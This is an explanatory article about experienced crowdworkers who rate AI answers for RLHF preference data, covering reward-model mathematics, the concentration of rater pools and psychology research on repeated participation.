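# Experienced crowdworkers and the preference data used to train language models

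## What preference data is and who supplies it

Preference data is a record of which of two AI answers a person preferred, or what score they gave a single answer. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, train their models partly on this data and also use it to compare models. The people who judge the answers are called raters. Some are ordinary users who click a thumb up or down, but many are paid. The paid raters include crowdworkers, whom an online platform pays by the task. A crowdworker may have done hundreds or thousands of tasks before first comparing two AI answers.

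Researchers who run surveys and psychology experiments recruit on the same kind of platform, and they have studied for years how a long history of participation affects a person's responses. This matters to developers because a habit that enough raters share can show up in the trained model's answers to all users.

### From one choice to a trained model

Preference data is used mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts which answers raters prefer and gives each answer a score. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language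 model to make high-scoring answers more likely. AI systems now supply some of the preference judgements too, but the proportion for the newest models is not public.

In one example, with a prompt borrowed from Lambert, a rater compares two answers to a question about how to sleep better. Answer A is long, with headings, numbered steps and bullet points. Answer B is a single sentence that recommends going to bed at the same time each night, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and keeping the bedroom quiet and dark. The rater picks A. In some early work, including Anthropic's, raters could also mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but the developers reduced the result to a simple choice before training on it. The reward model learns from the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

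The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer at the end, which turns a prompt and an answer into one number. Call the two numbers rA and rB. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, converts the difference between them into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the difference.

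Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The less expected choice, B, also changes the scores more. If 73 raters in 100 chose A, the adjustments cancel out and the gap between the scores stays at 1. If 82 chose A, the gap grows to about 1.5. Real datasets seldom contain a hundred judgments of one pair, so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs, but the adjustments work the same way.

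The formula has no term for the rater, so 82 choices in 100 produce the same gap whether the extra nine came from people who found A more useful or from people who had got into the habit of picking the longer answer. In the last step, the reward model scores answers to prompts no rater has seen, and whatever it learned about length affects those scores too.

### Relative and absolute judgement

The rater in the example made a relative judgement, that A is better than B. An absolute judgement rates one answer on its own, for example with a thumbs-up or a score from 1 to 5. The two are easy to confuse because developers often record relative judgements as numbers too, with 1 for "A is much better", 3 for a tie and 5 for "B is much better". According to Lambert, developers commonly train on relative judgements and keep absolute scores as supplementary information. They can also turn absolute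 scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one.

A relative judgement does not show whether either answer is good. Both may be wrong, with the chosen one less wrong, or both may be good. Lambert notes that models can still learn from such pairs if the raters label them well.

The distinction between scores and pairwise choices matters for experienced raters because a change in how someone judges can appear in one and not the other. If a rater grows stricter over a month and gives every answer one point less than before, the scores fall but the choices between pairs stay the same, just as adding the same constant to every reward leaves the Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. If a rater comes to like bullet points, the choices change, but the average score may hardly move because plain answers lose roughly what formatted ones gain. Checking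 only average scores would therefore reveal the added strictness but could miss the new preference for bullet points.

### Where raters come from

Much of the research on experienced participants took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that opened in 2005. Customers, known as requesters, posted small jobs called "human intelligence tasks" (HITs), and workers did them for a few cents each. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's documentation listed more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but that the company never said how many were still active at the end. The marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), its workers also became unavailable that day through SageMaker Ground Truth, an Amazon service for ordering labelled machine-learning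 data.

Findings about Mechanical Turk therefore describe a platform that no longer exists, though the people who worked there still have their experience. Krista Pawloski, a data worker and organiser who began in 2008 and went full time in 2012, told CNBC that many workers had already left for competing platforms. The Next Web names Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific as companies that now recruit people to train models. Prolific also supplies participants for academic studies, so it is the closest remaining equivalent to a shared pool of research participants and raters.

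Large developers say little about their raters, but disclosures by the developers and their contractors' workers suggest that they mostly find raters through intermediaries. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it partners with data work platforms, whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke a model into misbehaving). Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of a scoring exercise by the research centre, quotes the company as saying that its human-made data comes from internal teams and various outside vendors. Anthropic withheld further details as proprietary, and the Stanford researchers gave it no credit for disclosing its current instructions to data workers or their pay.

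虎嗅网's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude Code提升代码质量* (2026), a Chinese-language article that draws on reporting by Business Insider, describes a project that the data company Snorkel AI runs to improve Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. About 1,000 software engineers compare code from two models, choose the output they prefer and judge whether it meets the details of the prompt. Two of the engineers said the pay was $280 a task. A task usually takes about an hour, and some submissions go back and forth with Snorkel's reviewers. This is the same kind of preference data as in the sleep example, except that the raters are specialists.

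*The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes about 1,400 raters in the United States who work on Google's AI products but are employed by GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi. One of them, a former schoolteacher, joined in 2023 after a recruiter looking for teachers contacted him on LinkedIn. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week and had brought in staffing agencies to find more. Generalist raters started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually held a master's degree or a doctorate, got $20 or more for the same kind of work. An organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union estimated that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors. Google has not published this figure, and it is hard to check.

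Mercor recruits professionals through AI-conducted interviews. It says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). The feature describes Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. She first joined several hundred people who were writing prompts, ideal answers and criteria for judging answers. That project ended within days, and nobody told her whose model she was training. On her next project she assessed chatbot conversations on points such as tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions, which is absolute judgement. The feature also reports that AI companies now spend heavily on professionals who write down what good work looks like, whereas earlier work was more about scoring answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also lists underemployed writers, people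 with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and recent graduates with advanced degrees among this workforce.

Buyers tend to purchase preference data in a hurry. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks, with a batch of data each week. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Palazzolo reports in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that some labs, including Anthropic, have tried many data startups. A person can therefore rate for one firm and later for another, and the second firm may mistake an experienced rater for a beginner.

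### What experienced raters bring with them

Researchers use the term "non-naivety" for knowledge that participants bring from earlier studies or tasks and that can change their responses. The term covers at least three things, which need different remedies.

The simplest kind of experience is having seen the same material before. A participant who has already seen a puzzle may remember the answer. Exact repeats may be uncommon in preference data, but near repeats are almost guaranteed, because developers want comparisons between answers from the current family of models. A rater who stays on a contract for six weeks repeatedly reads the same phrases and the same layout.

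General experience with studies carries over to material the person has never seen. Someone who has done a thousand online tasks recognises an attention check (a question with a known right answer, included to catch people who are not reading) and can often guess what the researcher is looking for. The equivalent for an experienced rater would be a quick routine for getting through two columns of text.

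Experienced crowdworkers also know how a platform pays and checks its workers. On Mechanical Turk, requesters paid only for work they accepted, and they had 30 days to approve or reject a finished HIT before the system approved it automatically. Kauffman, who relied on the platform as a full-time job, recalls in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions that faulty algorithms set off. Workers in that position had good reason to learn which responses would be accepted, and data workers still do. Mercor requires monitoring software on the worker's computer, and Fraizer reports that content moderators at GlobalLogic had to maintain 97 per cent accuracy. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics and time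 pressure among the workers' complaints. If "accuracy" in a rating job means agreement with a reviewer, the safe choice is the answer the reviewer would pick, even if the rater disagrees with it.

Rating experience is different from carelessness, tiredness and subject expertise. A careless rater may be new, and an experienced one may read every word and still judge by a rule that a newcomer would not use. Satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to get by, can happen with or without experience. Tiredness builds up within a session and should lift after a night's sleep, whereas a habit formed over months of rating will remain. Subject expertise comes from outside the rating work. On her first day as a rater, an engineer on the Snorkel project can see that a piece of code will break. GlobalLogic's higher pay grade went with degrees, so it would be a poor guide to who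 had rated the most.

Fatigue, general practice, familiarity with particular material and responses to checking can all combine in the same rater. A tired rater probably falls back on routines learned through practice, and one who knows that reviewers check only a few items can be careless on the others with little risk of being caught. But the effects of these influences differ. Familiarity with particular material should affect old items more than new ones. A response to the checking system should change when the checks change. The effect of general practice should grow with the number of tasks done and appear on new material even when the rater has rested and nobody is checking.

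### What the evidence has to answer

A habituated rater is one whose way of judging has changed through doing many similar tasks. Whether such raters are common and which way their judgements move are largely unsettled questions. In the chapter on preference data, Lambert lists this among the field's open questions: "How does repetitive labeling of preference data shift one's preferences?" Another is whether professional crowdworkers follow their instructions or their own values. Elsewhere in the book, Lambert includes a shift in preferences over a long run of labelling among the influences that reward modelling leaves out, because the usual method assumes that each judgement is independent of earlier ones. This omission is a reason to look for an effect, but it doesn't establish the effect's size or direction.

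Comparing veterans with newcomers will not settle whether experience changes how people rate. Veterans are the people who neither quit nor were removed by a platform, so they may have judged differently from the start. A cleaner comparison is between the same people early and late, on the same material, or between people randomly assigned to do more or less rating. Even good evidence from surveys and experiments comes from participants answering questions about themselves or solving problems, and researchers still have to test whether it holds for raters choosing between two chatbot answers.

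Whether a change in a rater's judgement counts as a departure depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose the guidelines tell raters to mark down padding, and over a month a rater comes to prefer short answers. The rater's judgement has moved away from the rater's first-day opinion and towards the instructions, which is the purpose of a contract's calibration weeks. If the people who will use the model like longer answers, it has also moved away from what those users prefer.

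## Measuring how experienced and how concentrated a rater pool is

To find out whether experience has shaped a dataset, one must first measure how much online work its raters had already done and how evenly the labels were divided among them. A pool can be experienced without being concentrated, or the reverse. If a developer pays 20,000 survey veterans for one comparison each, the pool is experienced but no single rater has much influence on the data. If 20 newcomers do a whole contract, they start with no experience and finish with a lot, and each one's taste accounts for about a twentieth of the data.

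Most of the public figures come from Mechanical Turk, where researchers could follow a worker's identifier from one study to the next.

### Workers and work on Mechanical Turk

A laboratory that posted a study could reach only a small fraction of the 500,000 workers that Amazon listed. In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) estimated how many it could reach using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish. An ecologist marks the fish in a first catch, releases them, and checks what share of the next catch is marked. A smaller share indicates a larger population.

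In one example, two researchers each posted a survey in spring 2015 for US workers with good approval records. One survey attracted 9,950 workers and the other 3,014. Of the workers in the smaller survey, 1,839, or 61 per cent, also took the larger one. If the larger survey reached the same share of the whole pool, the pool held 9,950/0.61, or about 16,300 workers.

For their main estimate, Stewart and colleagues pooled 114,460 sessions that seven laboratories ran between January 2012 and March 2015, and used a version of the method that allows for workers joining and leaving. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months. Half of them left within about seven months and were replaced. Large batches of tasks reached more workers than small ones, but higher pay did not. This may be because the most active workers took new tasks quickly, so small batches ran out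 before others saw them.

Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, got much larger numbers from the records of TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers run studies on Mechanical Turk. They counted 250,810 workers who had completed at least one HIT through TurkPrime. From 2016 to 2018 there were 80,000 to 85,000 active US workers a year, and more than half of each year's workers were new to the records. These figures are compatible with the estimate of 7,300 because that estimate covers only the workers one laboratory could draw on in a quarter. Robinson and colleagues also think laboratories shrank their own pools, because most required at least 100 completed HITs, which excluded about 35 per cent of workers.

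Workers with fewer than 1,000 completed HITs made up 72.4 per cent of the workforce but did only 12.3 per cent of the HITs. The most active 5.7 per cent, about 4,850 people in a typical year, did 42.2 per cent. Workers with more than 5,000 HITs supplied nearly two thirds of the responses, so a response drawn at random probably came from a veteran, even though most workers were inexperienced. A reward model learns from responses, so the veterans' share of the responses matters more for training than their share of the workforce.

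Even these figures may understate experience, because Robinson and colleagues inferred each worker's history from the strictest entry requirement the worker had met. A worker with 20,000 HITs who had only taken studies requiring 500 would have been counted as having 500.

Records from a few laboratories show less concentration. Across 132 academic studies from the platform's earlier years, 7,498 workers completed 16,408 HITs. The busiest 1 per cent did 11 per cent of them, and the busiest 10 per cent did 41 per cent. Someone who had done thousands of HITs for other customers might appear in these records only once or twice.

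### Experience on Prolific

Prolific matters more now that Mechanical Turk has closed, but its most detailed public figures on experience are seven years old. In December 2019, the company counted the lifetime submissions of participants who had completed a study in the previous 90 days, and it reported in a blog post that half had made at least 44. In a single week, the busiest 5 per cent of participants supplied 20 per cent of the responses. Prolific contrasts this with 40 per cent for the top 5 per cent on Mechanical Turk, but that figure covers several years of work, so the two aren't directly comparable. Part of the difference may come from Prolific's rule that participants who have recently spent less time on studies get priority when studies are scarce. The company relaxes this rule when studies fill slowly, and the busiest participants then take more.

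Forty-four submissions add up to only about six hours of work if each takes 8.4 minutes, the median length of a Prolific study in 2022. That median comes from *What over 1,000,000 participants tell us about online research protocols* (2023), which analyses records from Prolific and the experiment-hosting company Gorilla.

Prolific's *Don't let participant recruitment slow your research down* lists more than 200,000 active participants, while its *Get high-quality, 100% human data in minutes* lists more than 300,000. Both are undated company pages. Damer (2016) announced a filter that lets researchers set a minimum or maximum number of previous submissions for participants, and about 11 per cent of the studies on Prolific in 2022 used it. A developer who recruits raters there can therefore control this part of their experience from the start instead of relying on averages.

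### The effective number of raters

A headcount is misleading when a few raters do most of the work. The effective number of raters is the number of equally active raters whose labels would be as concentrated as the actual pool's. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each rater's share of the labels. If ten raters each provide a tenth of the labels, the effective number is 1/(10 × 0.01), or 10. If one of the ten provides 91 per cent of the labels and the others provide 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2.

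If 1,000 raters divided the work as unevenly as the workers on Mechanical Turk did, 57 of them would give 42.2 per cent of the labels and the other 943 would give the rest. With equal shares within each group, the sum of the squared shares would be 0.422²/57 + 0.578²/943, or about 0.00348, and the effective number of raters would be the reciprocal, about 287. Real shares would also vary within each group, which would lower the effective number.

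An auditor who has only the mean and standard deviation of the number of labels per rater can still calculate how many equally active raters the pool is equivalent to. This number is the headcount divided by 1 + (standard deviation / mean)². In the pool of 132 academic studies, 7,498 workers completed an average of 2.24 HITs each, with a standard deviation of 3.19, so they were equivalent to roughly 2,500 equally active workers.

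Concentration also affects how much a large dataset can reveal about people's preferences. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often raters choose the longer answer. Some raters lean towards length more than others, so two labels from the same person tend to be slightly more alike than two labels from different people. Let ρ be the correlation between labels from the same rater, N the number of labels, and E the effective number of raters. Part of the random error in the average comes from individual labels and shrinks as N grows. The part that comes from differences between raters shrinks only as E grows. The number of independent labels that would give the same precision is

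1 / [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ/E]

With a correlation of 0.05 and 287 effective raters, 100,000 labels are equivalent to about 5,450 independent ones. If the raters chose the longer answer 60 per cent of the time, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points either way, compared with 0.3 for 100,000 independent labels. Buying another 100,000 labels from the same people in the same proportions would raise the effective number of labels only to about 5,600. Dividing the original 100,000 equally among the 1,000 raters would raise it to about 16,800.

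The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.01 the dataset would be equivalent to about 22,400 independent labels, and at 0.2 about 1,400. The formula also assumes that the raters are a random sample of some larger group and all judge a similar mix of prompts. It covers only the differences between raters. If all 1,000 have acquired the same preference for long answers, spreading the work more evenly makes the average more precise but brings it no closer to what a newcomer would choose.

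### Who rated the published datasets

Early preference datasets came from small groups. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for the project through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The researchers trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. However the work was divided, the effective number of raters was at most about 40.

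The number of comparisons was far larger, because each contractor ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, all from one person's reading of one prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such comparisons into the dataset as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, learning details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together. The correlation here is within a task rather than across all of a rater's work, but it likewise makes the number of labels overstate the amount of independent data.

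"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" tested how much a reward model depends on the people whose choices it was trained on. The study split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the choices made by the group left out of training, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups included in it. So most of what the models learned applied to other contractors. But the same company had selected and briefed all the contractors, and any habit they shared would have helped the models predict the fifth group's choices.

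An earlier OpenAI project, on answering questions with a web browser, relied even more on a few people. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that 10 contractors from Upwork and 46 from the data company Surge AI supplied the data, and that the top five people provided around half of it. These figures cover both comparisons and demonstrations, in which contractors did the task themselves. The effective number was at most about 18, which assumes that the top five contributed equally and that the other 51 did too.

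For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic first invited US workers on Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's "Master" qualification. The qualification marks a strong record on the platform, so these raters were already experienced crowdworkers. Roughly 20 of them soon produced about 80 per cent of the data. The researchers reviewed these 20 and kept a list of workers for the rest of the project, chosen mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, and not for agreement about which answer was better. They also hired people on Upwork, but Mechanical Turk workers produced about 80 per cent of the final datasets, which contain some 160,000 comparisons.

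The group's membership changed over time, and Bai and colleagues thought the quality of the workers had probably improved. They also thought that people who had done the task many times might have drifted towards more esoteric conversations, since the researchers discouraged repetition, but they did not measure this drift. If it happened, practice changed the prompts in the dataset and perhaps the workers' choices too.

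Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, give a fuller account of the people behind a related Anthropic dataset of 38,961 attempts to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. They recruited 307 workers from Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About 50 of the 324 made about 80 per cent of the attempts, an average of over 600 conversations each, compared with fewer than 30 for each of the others. Workers picked the more harmful of two answers at every turn, and most conversations had one to four turns, so a typical member of these 50 made roughly 600 to 2,500 choices. Workers could finish at least ten conversations an hour, so the job would have taken that person about 60 hours at most. That is still about ten times as much work as 44 average Prolific studies, all on one task.

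This concentration also limits what we can learn from a demographic survey. Ganguli and colleagues received survey answers from 115 of the 324 workers, and 66 per cent of the workforce appeared to have at least a college degree. They collected the data anonymously and could not link the answers to the attempts, so the proportion of attempts made by graduates is unknown.

Recent evaluation data can look very different. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, who work at Prolific, recruited 23,404 of its participants for HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026). Each person talked to two anonymous models at once and then compared them on five points, such as communication style and overall quality. If the dataset's 119,890 judgements count the five points separately, they represent about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per person, even though people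 could take part again in later batches. At that rate, HUMAINE alone would have given participants little practice at rating. But since they all came from Prolific, many had probably done dozens of other studies.

The table gives the highest effective number that the published figures allow, which is the value if everyone within a reported group were equally active. The true values are probably lower.

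| Source | Raters | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | 56 contractors; 5 gave about 50% of the data | 18 |
| Bai and colleagues, early data | About 20 crowdworkers gave about 80% | 31 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | 40 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers; about 50 made about 80% of attempts | 77 |
| Petrova and colleagues | 23,404 Prolific participants | 23,404 |

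An auditor needs to know which labels came from the same person to replace these limits with exact values. Anthropic's published red-team data includes an arbitrary identifier for each worker and a field showing whether the worker came from Upwork or Mechanical Turk. Each record in the helpful and harmless data contains only the chosen and rejected texts. Outsiders can therefore calculate the effective number for the attempts to provoke the model, but not for the comparisons that developers are more likely to train on. Some of the harmlessness comparisons came from the same red-team conversations, so matching the texts might recover some of the missing information.

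Two other datasets, PRISM (2024) and PluriHarms (2026), evidently link scores to raters, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses both person by person. The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. Without rater identifiers, no one could tell whether this inconsistency was widespread or came from a few erratic people.

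### What the counts leave out

Every count of a worker's experience leaves out work that the counter has no record of. TurkPrime had no record of HITs that workers did for requesters who didn't use it, so some of its "new" workers may have been on Mechanical Turk for years. Prolific's filter counts only submissions on Prolific, so a Mechanical Turk veteran who moved there would start at zero. Even within one platform, laboratories can share many of their workers. Stewart and colleagues found that 36 per cent of their workers had taken part in studies for more than one of the seven laboratories, and hundreds of other laboratories were recruiting at the same time.

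A count also treats unlike tasks as equal. A HIT might be a few seconds of tagging images or a long questionnaire, and neither gives much practice at choosing between two chatbot answers. For a study of habituated raters, 500 earlier comparisons of AI answers are likely to matter more than 5,000 assorted HITs, but platform totals rank the person with 5,000 HITs far higher. Totals also don't show when the work was done, so someone who did 1,000 comparisons last month has the same total as someone who did them three years ago.

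Average turnover can hide a group of long-term workers. Although half of a laboratory's pool left within about seven months, Stewart and colleagues found that more people than their model predicted took part in ten or more of the 13 quarters they covered. These people are the most likely to have formed habits, and a figure for the average worker gives almost no information about them.

Identifiers seldom help across datasets, because each developer or vendor assigns its own. The same person could be rater 12 in one company's data and rater 305 in another's, and an auditor who combined the two datasets would count that person twice and overestimate the effective number of raters. Unless vendors share their records, the practical remedy is to ask raters when they join how many AI answers they have compared before, on any platform, and how recently. Their answers will be rough, and some people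 will understate their experience if they think a project wants beginners.

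## What repeated participation does to people's answers

A record of 5,000 earlier tasks shows that a rater is experienced, but not whether the experience changed the rater's judgements. The most direct way to find out is to give the same people the same task twice. Psychologists have done this with several kinds of task, and people's answers shifted after a single earlier exposure on some but hardly changed on others. How much experience affects comparisons of two AI answers therefore depends largely on which of these tasks they resemble.

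### Twelve tasks, done twice

The main experiment, reported in *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015), retested people who had taken part in Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments to see whether the original results held. They did the same 12 tasks again a few days, a week or a month later. The tasks compared groups who saw different versions of the material, called conditions. The second time, some people got the same condition as before and others got a different one.

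The average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 with repeated participation, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. These figures are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If the answers follow a normal curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group has about a 72 per cent chance of scoring above a random person from the other group when d is 0.82, and about a 67 per cent chance when it is 0.63. A researcher would need about 70 per cent more participants to have the same chance of detecting the smaller effect, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d.

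The effect shrank most among people who had changed condition. An anchoring task, a standard kind of judgement experiment, shows one way this can happen. One group first considers whether Mount Everest is higher than 2,000 feet, another whether it is higher than 45,000 feet, and both then estimate its height. Suppose the averages are 15,000 and 35,000 feet. The researchers then swap the questions, and a quarter of each group repeat their old estimates while the rest answer as the other group did. The averages become 20,000 and 30,000 feet, so the difference falls from 20,000 feet to 10,000. If everyone had kept the same question, repeating old estimates would have left the difference at 20,000 feet.

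Chandler and colleagues had no direct evidence of the cause. Besides people repeating old answers, they suggested practice, further thought about the tasks and a motive to perform in a particular way. The earlier experiment could also affect people who did not remember it. Boyes (2016), in *Does using non-naive participants influence effect size in experiments?*, quotes their warning that asking people whether they have taken part before misses some who have, including some whose behaviour changed a lot. An auditor should therefore not rely on raters to say whether they have seen a particular prompt.

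The experiment is limited evidence about raters because it measured the effect of one repeat, and a rater may do thousands of similar comparisons. A smaller effect can also reflect better answers. The number in the anchoring question has no bearing on the mountain's height, so a participant who has learned to ignore it judges better than before.

Experience can also matter when researchers compare different people. Using data from more than 11,000 respondents, Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson (2023) identify experience as one of four characteristics that alter the results of many behavioural interventions and measures of preference. The others are attentiveness, the ability to reason about new problems, and accumulated knowledge. Two laboratories running the same study can find effects of different sizes because their participants differ in these characteristics. Veterans and newcomers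 may differ in the other three as well as in experience.

### Where repetition made no difference

Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, expected that repeated participation would not affect the results of some experiments. They ran nine well-known ones on Mechanical Turk and invited the same people back three or four days later. In each experiment, 80 of the returning participants saw exactly the same material, and the other 80 followed the same procedure with new words or pictures.

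In one of the nine experiments, the flanker task, people respond to the letter in the middle of a row and are slower when the letters around it call for a different response. In another, they study a list of related words and later mistakenly recognise a related word that was not on it. The remaining experiments covered other effects on reaction time and memory, such as better recall for words at the beginning and end of a list.

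All nine effects appeared in both waves, and none shrank. Zwaan and colleagues had planned to test whether a 25 per cent reduction or no reduction fitted the data better, but they dropped the analysis because the second-wave effects were, if anything, larger. It made no difference whether people saw old or new material.

They point out that in all the tasks each person saw both versions, so there was no other condition to discover later, and that the purpose was hard to guess. Practice did make people faster in many of the tasks, but getting faster overall need not change the effect. If someone takes 450 milliseconds on easy flanker trials and 500 on hard ones, and practice takes 40 milliseconds off both, the difference is still 50 milliseconds.

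Zwaan and colleagues chose effects known to be robust, and they acknowledge that some of the workers may have done similar experiments before the first wave. Their result is good evidence that one more repetition does not change these effects, but weaker evidence that a complete beginner would respond like an experienced worker.

Choosing between two AI answers has only one of the two protective features, which is that the rater sees both answers, just as a participant in the flanker task sees both kinds of trial. But the rater knows the purpose, because the instructions ask for the better answer, and has time to think about what "better" means and to apply a rule learned on earlier pairs. In this respect rating is more like the judgement tasks, where effects did shrink.

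### Remembered answers to a familiar puzzle

The Cognitive Reflection Test is a set of three short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Researchers used the test so often on Mechanical Turk that it became useful for studying what happens when people see the same question repeatedly.

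In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, Woike (2019) gave each of 1,966 workers one of four versions of the puzzle. Among those who had seen it before, the share who solved the original rose with the number of HITs they had done, to about 80 per cent in the most experienced group. Workers who said it was new to them did about equally well however many HITs they had done. General experience with online tasks apparently helped little without exposure to this question.

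The altered versions show that some experienced workers had learned the answer to the original problem. In one version, the bat cost $1.00, so the ball cost 10 cents, but 13.3 per cent of workers answered 5 cents, the solution to the original. These workers had completed more HITs than those who answered correctly, by 0.8 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Another version asked for the price of the bat, and 57 per cent of workers gave one of the two usual answers for the ball. They answered faster than people who gave a price for the bat, which suggests that many were recalling an answer to a question they had not read closely.

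A third version kept the puzzle's structure but used a golden bat, a golden ball and new prices. Experience was not reliably related to success on this version. In a later study, Woike gave workers two new trick puzzles, and most answers were again the tempting wrong ones, so years of exposure to trick questions had done little to prepare workers for unfamiliar ones.

People also remembered wrong solutions. Of the 658 workers in that later study who had seen the bat-and-ball puzzle before, nearly two thirds said they had memorised how to solve it, but 41 per cent of these still gave the wrong answer of 10 cents. Only 35 of the 658 had ever received feedback on an answer, and 86 per cent of those 35 solved the puzzle, compared with 53 per cent of the rest. The group that received feedback is small and may have differed in other ways, but without feedback a person has no obvious reason to drop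 a faulty method.

Woike also describes an experiment by Raoelison and De Neys that comes closer to the repetition in rating work. They gave 62 people 110 problems in a row, including 50 variants of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Most people's performance did not change with repetition. Thirty-eight were always wrong, 14 were always right, and 10 improved.

Over longer periods, practice can raise scores without much changing who does well. Stagnaro and colleagues analysed data from more than 3,000 repeat participants and found that 26 per cent scored higher on their last test than on their first and 10 per cent scored lower, but the correlation between the two scores was 0.81. Similarly, accuracy could improve across a developer's whole pool of raters while those who were best in the first week remain the best in the sixth.

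### Experience in cooperation games

Research on cooperation looks more relevant to rating than research on puzzles does, because preferences often have no right answer. For a time, it also seemed to offer a striking example of experience changing people's first reactions.

The research used a game in which each of four players receives, say, $4 and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with $8. But players get back only 50 cents of each dollar they contribute, so they always earn more by keeping their money. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people gave more when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. They argued that people's first impulse is to cooperate because daily life rewards it, but on reflection they realize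 that they earn more in this game by being selfish.

In 2014 Rand and colleagues reviewed their own studies on Mechanical Turk and found that the effect had shrunk over time and then disappeared. By then, US workers reported having played a median of ten such games. The effect still appeared among people who said they had never played one, and Rand and colleagues concluded that experience had probably caused the decline. If so, a modest amount of practice with an artificial task had overridden a habit formed in ordinary life. Practice might override a rater's everyday reaction to an answer just as easily.

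Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014), in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, tested whether experience had removed the effect by running the game only with workers who said they were new to it. If it had, these workers should have given more when hurried than when made to wait. Instead, those who had to hurry gave an average of 19.4 cents out of 40, and those who had to wait gave 21.7. With only 74 people in the analysis, the margin of error on the difference was about 7 cents either way, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

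Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also questioned how Rand and colleagues measured experience. Anyone who had played even once counted as experienced, regardless of how many games they had played, how long ago, or what they had learned. One short game seems unlikely to change intuitions formed over a lifetime. In Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first experiment, only 10 per cent of participants could correctly work out a payoff. The rest may have had little idea that they would earn more by being selfish, and they would not necessarily have learned this by playing again.

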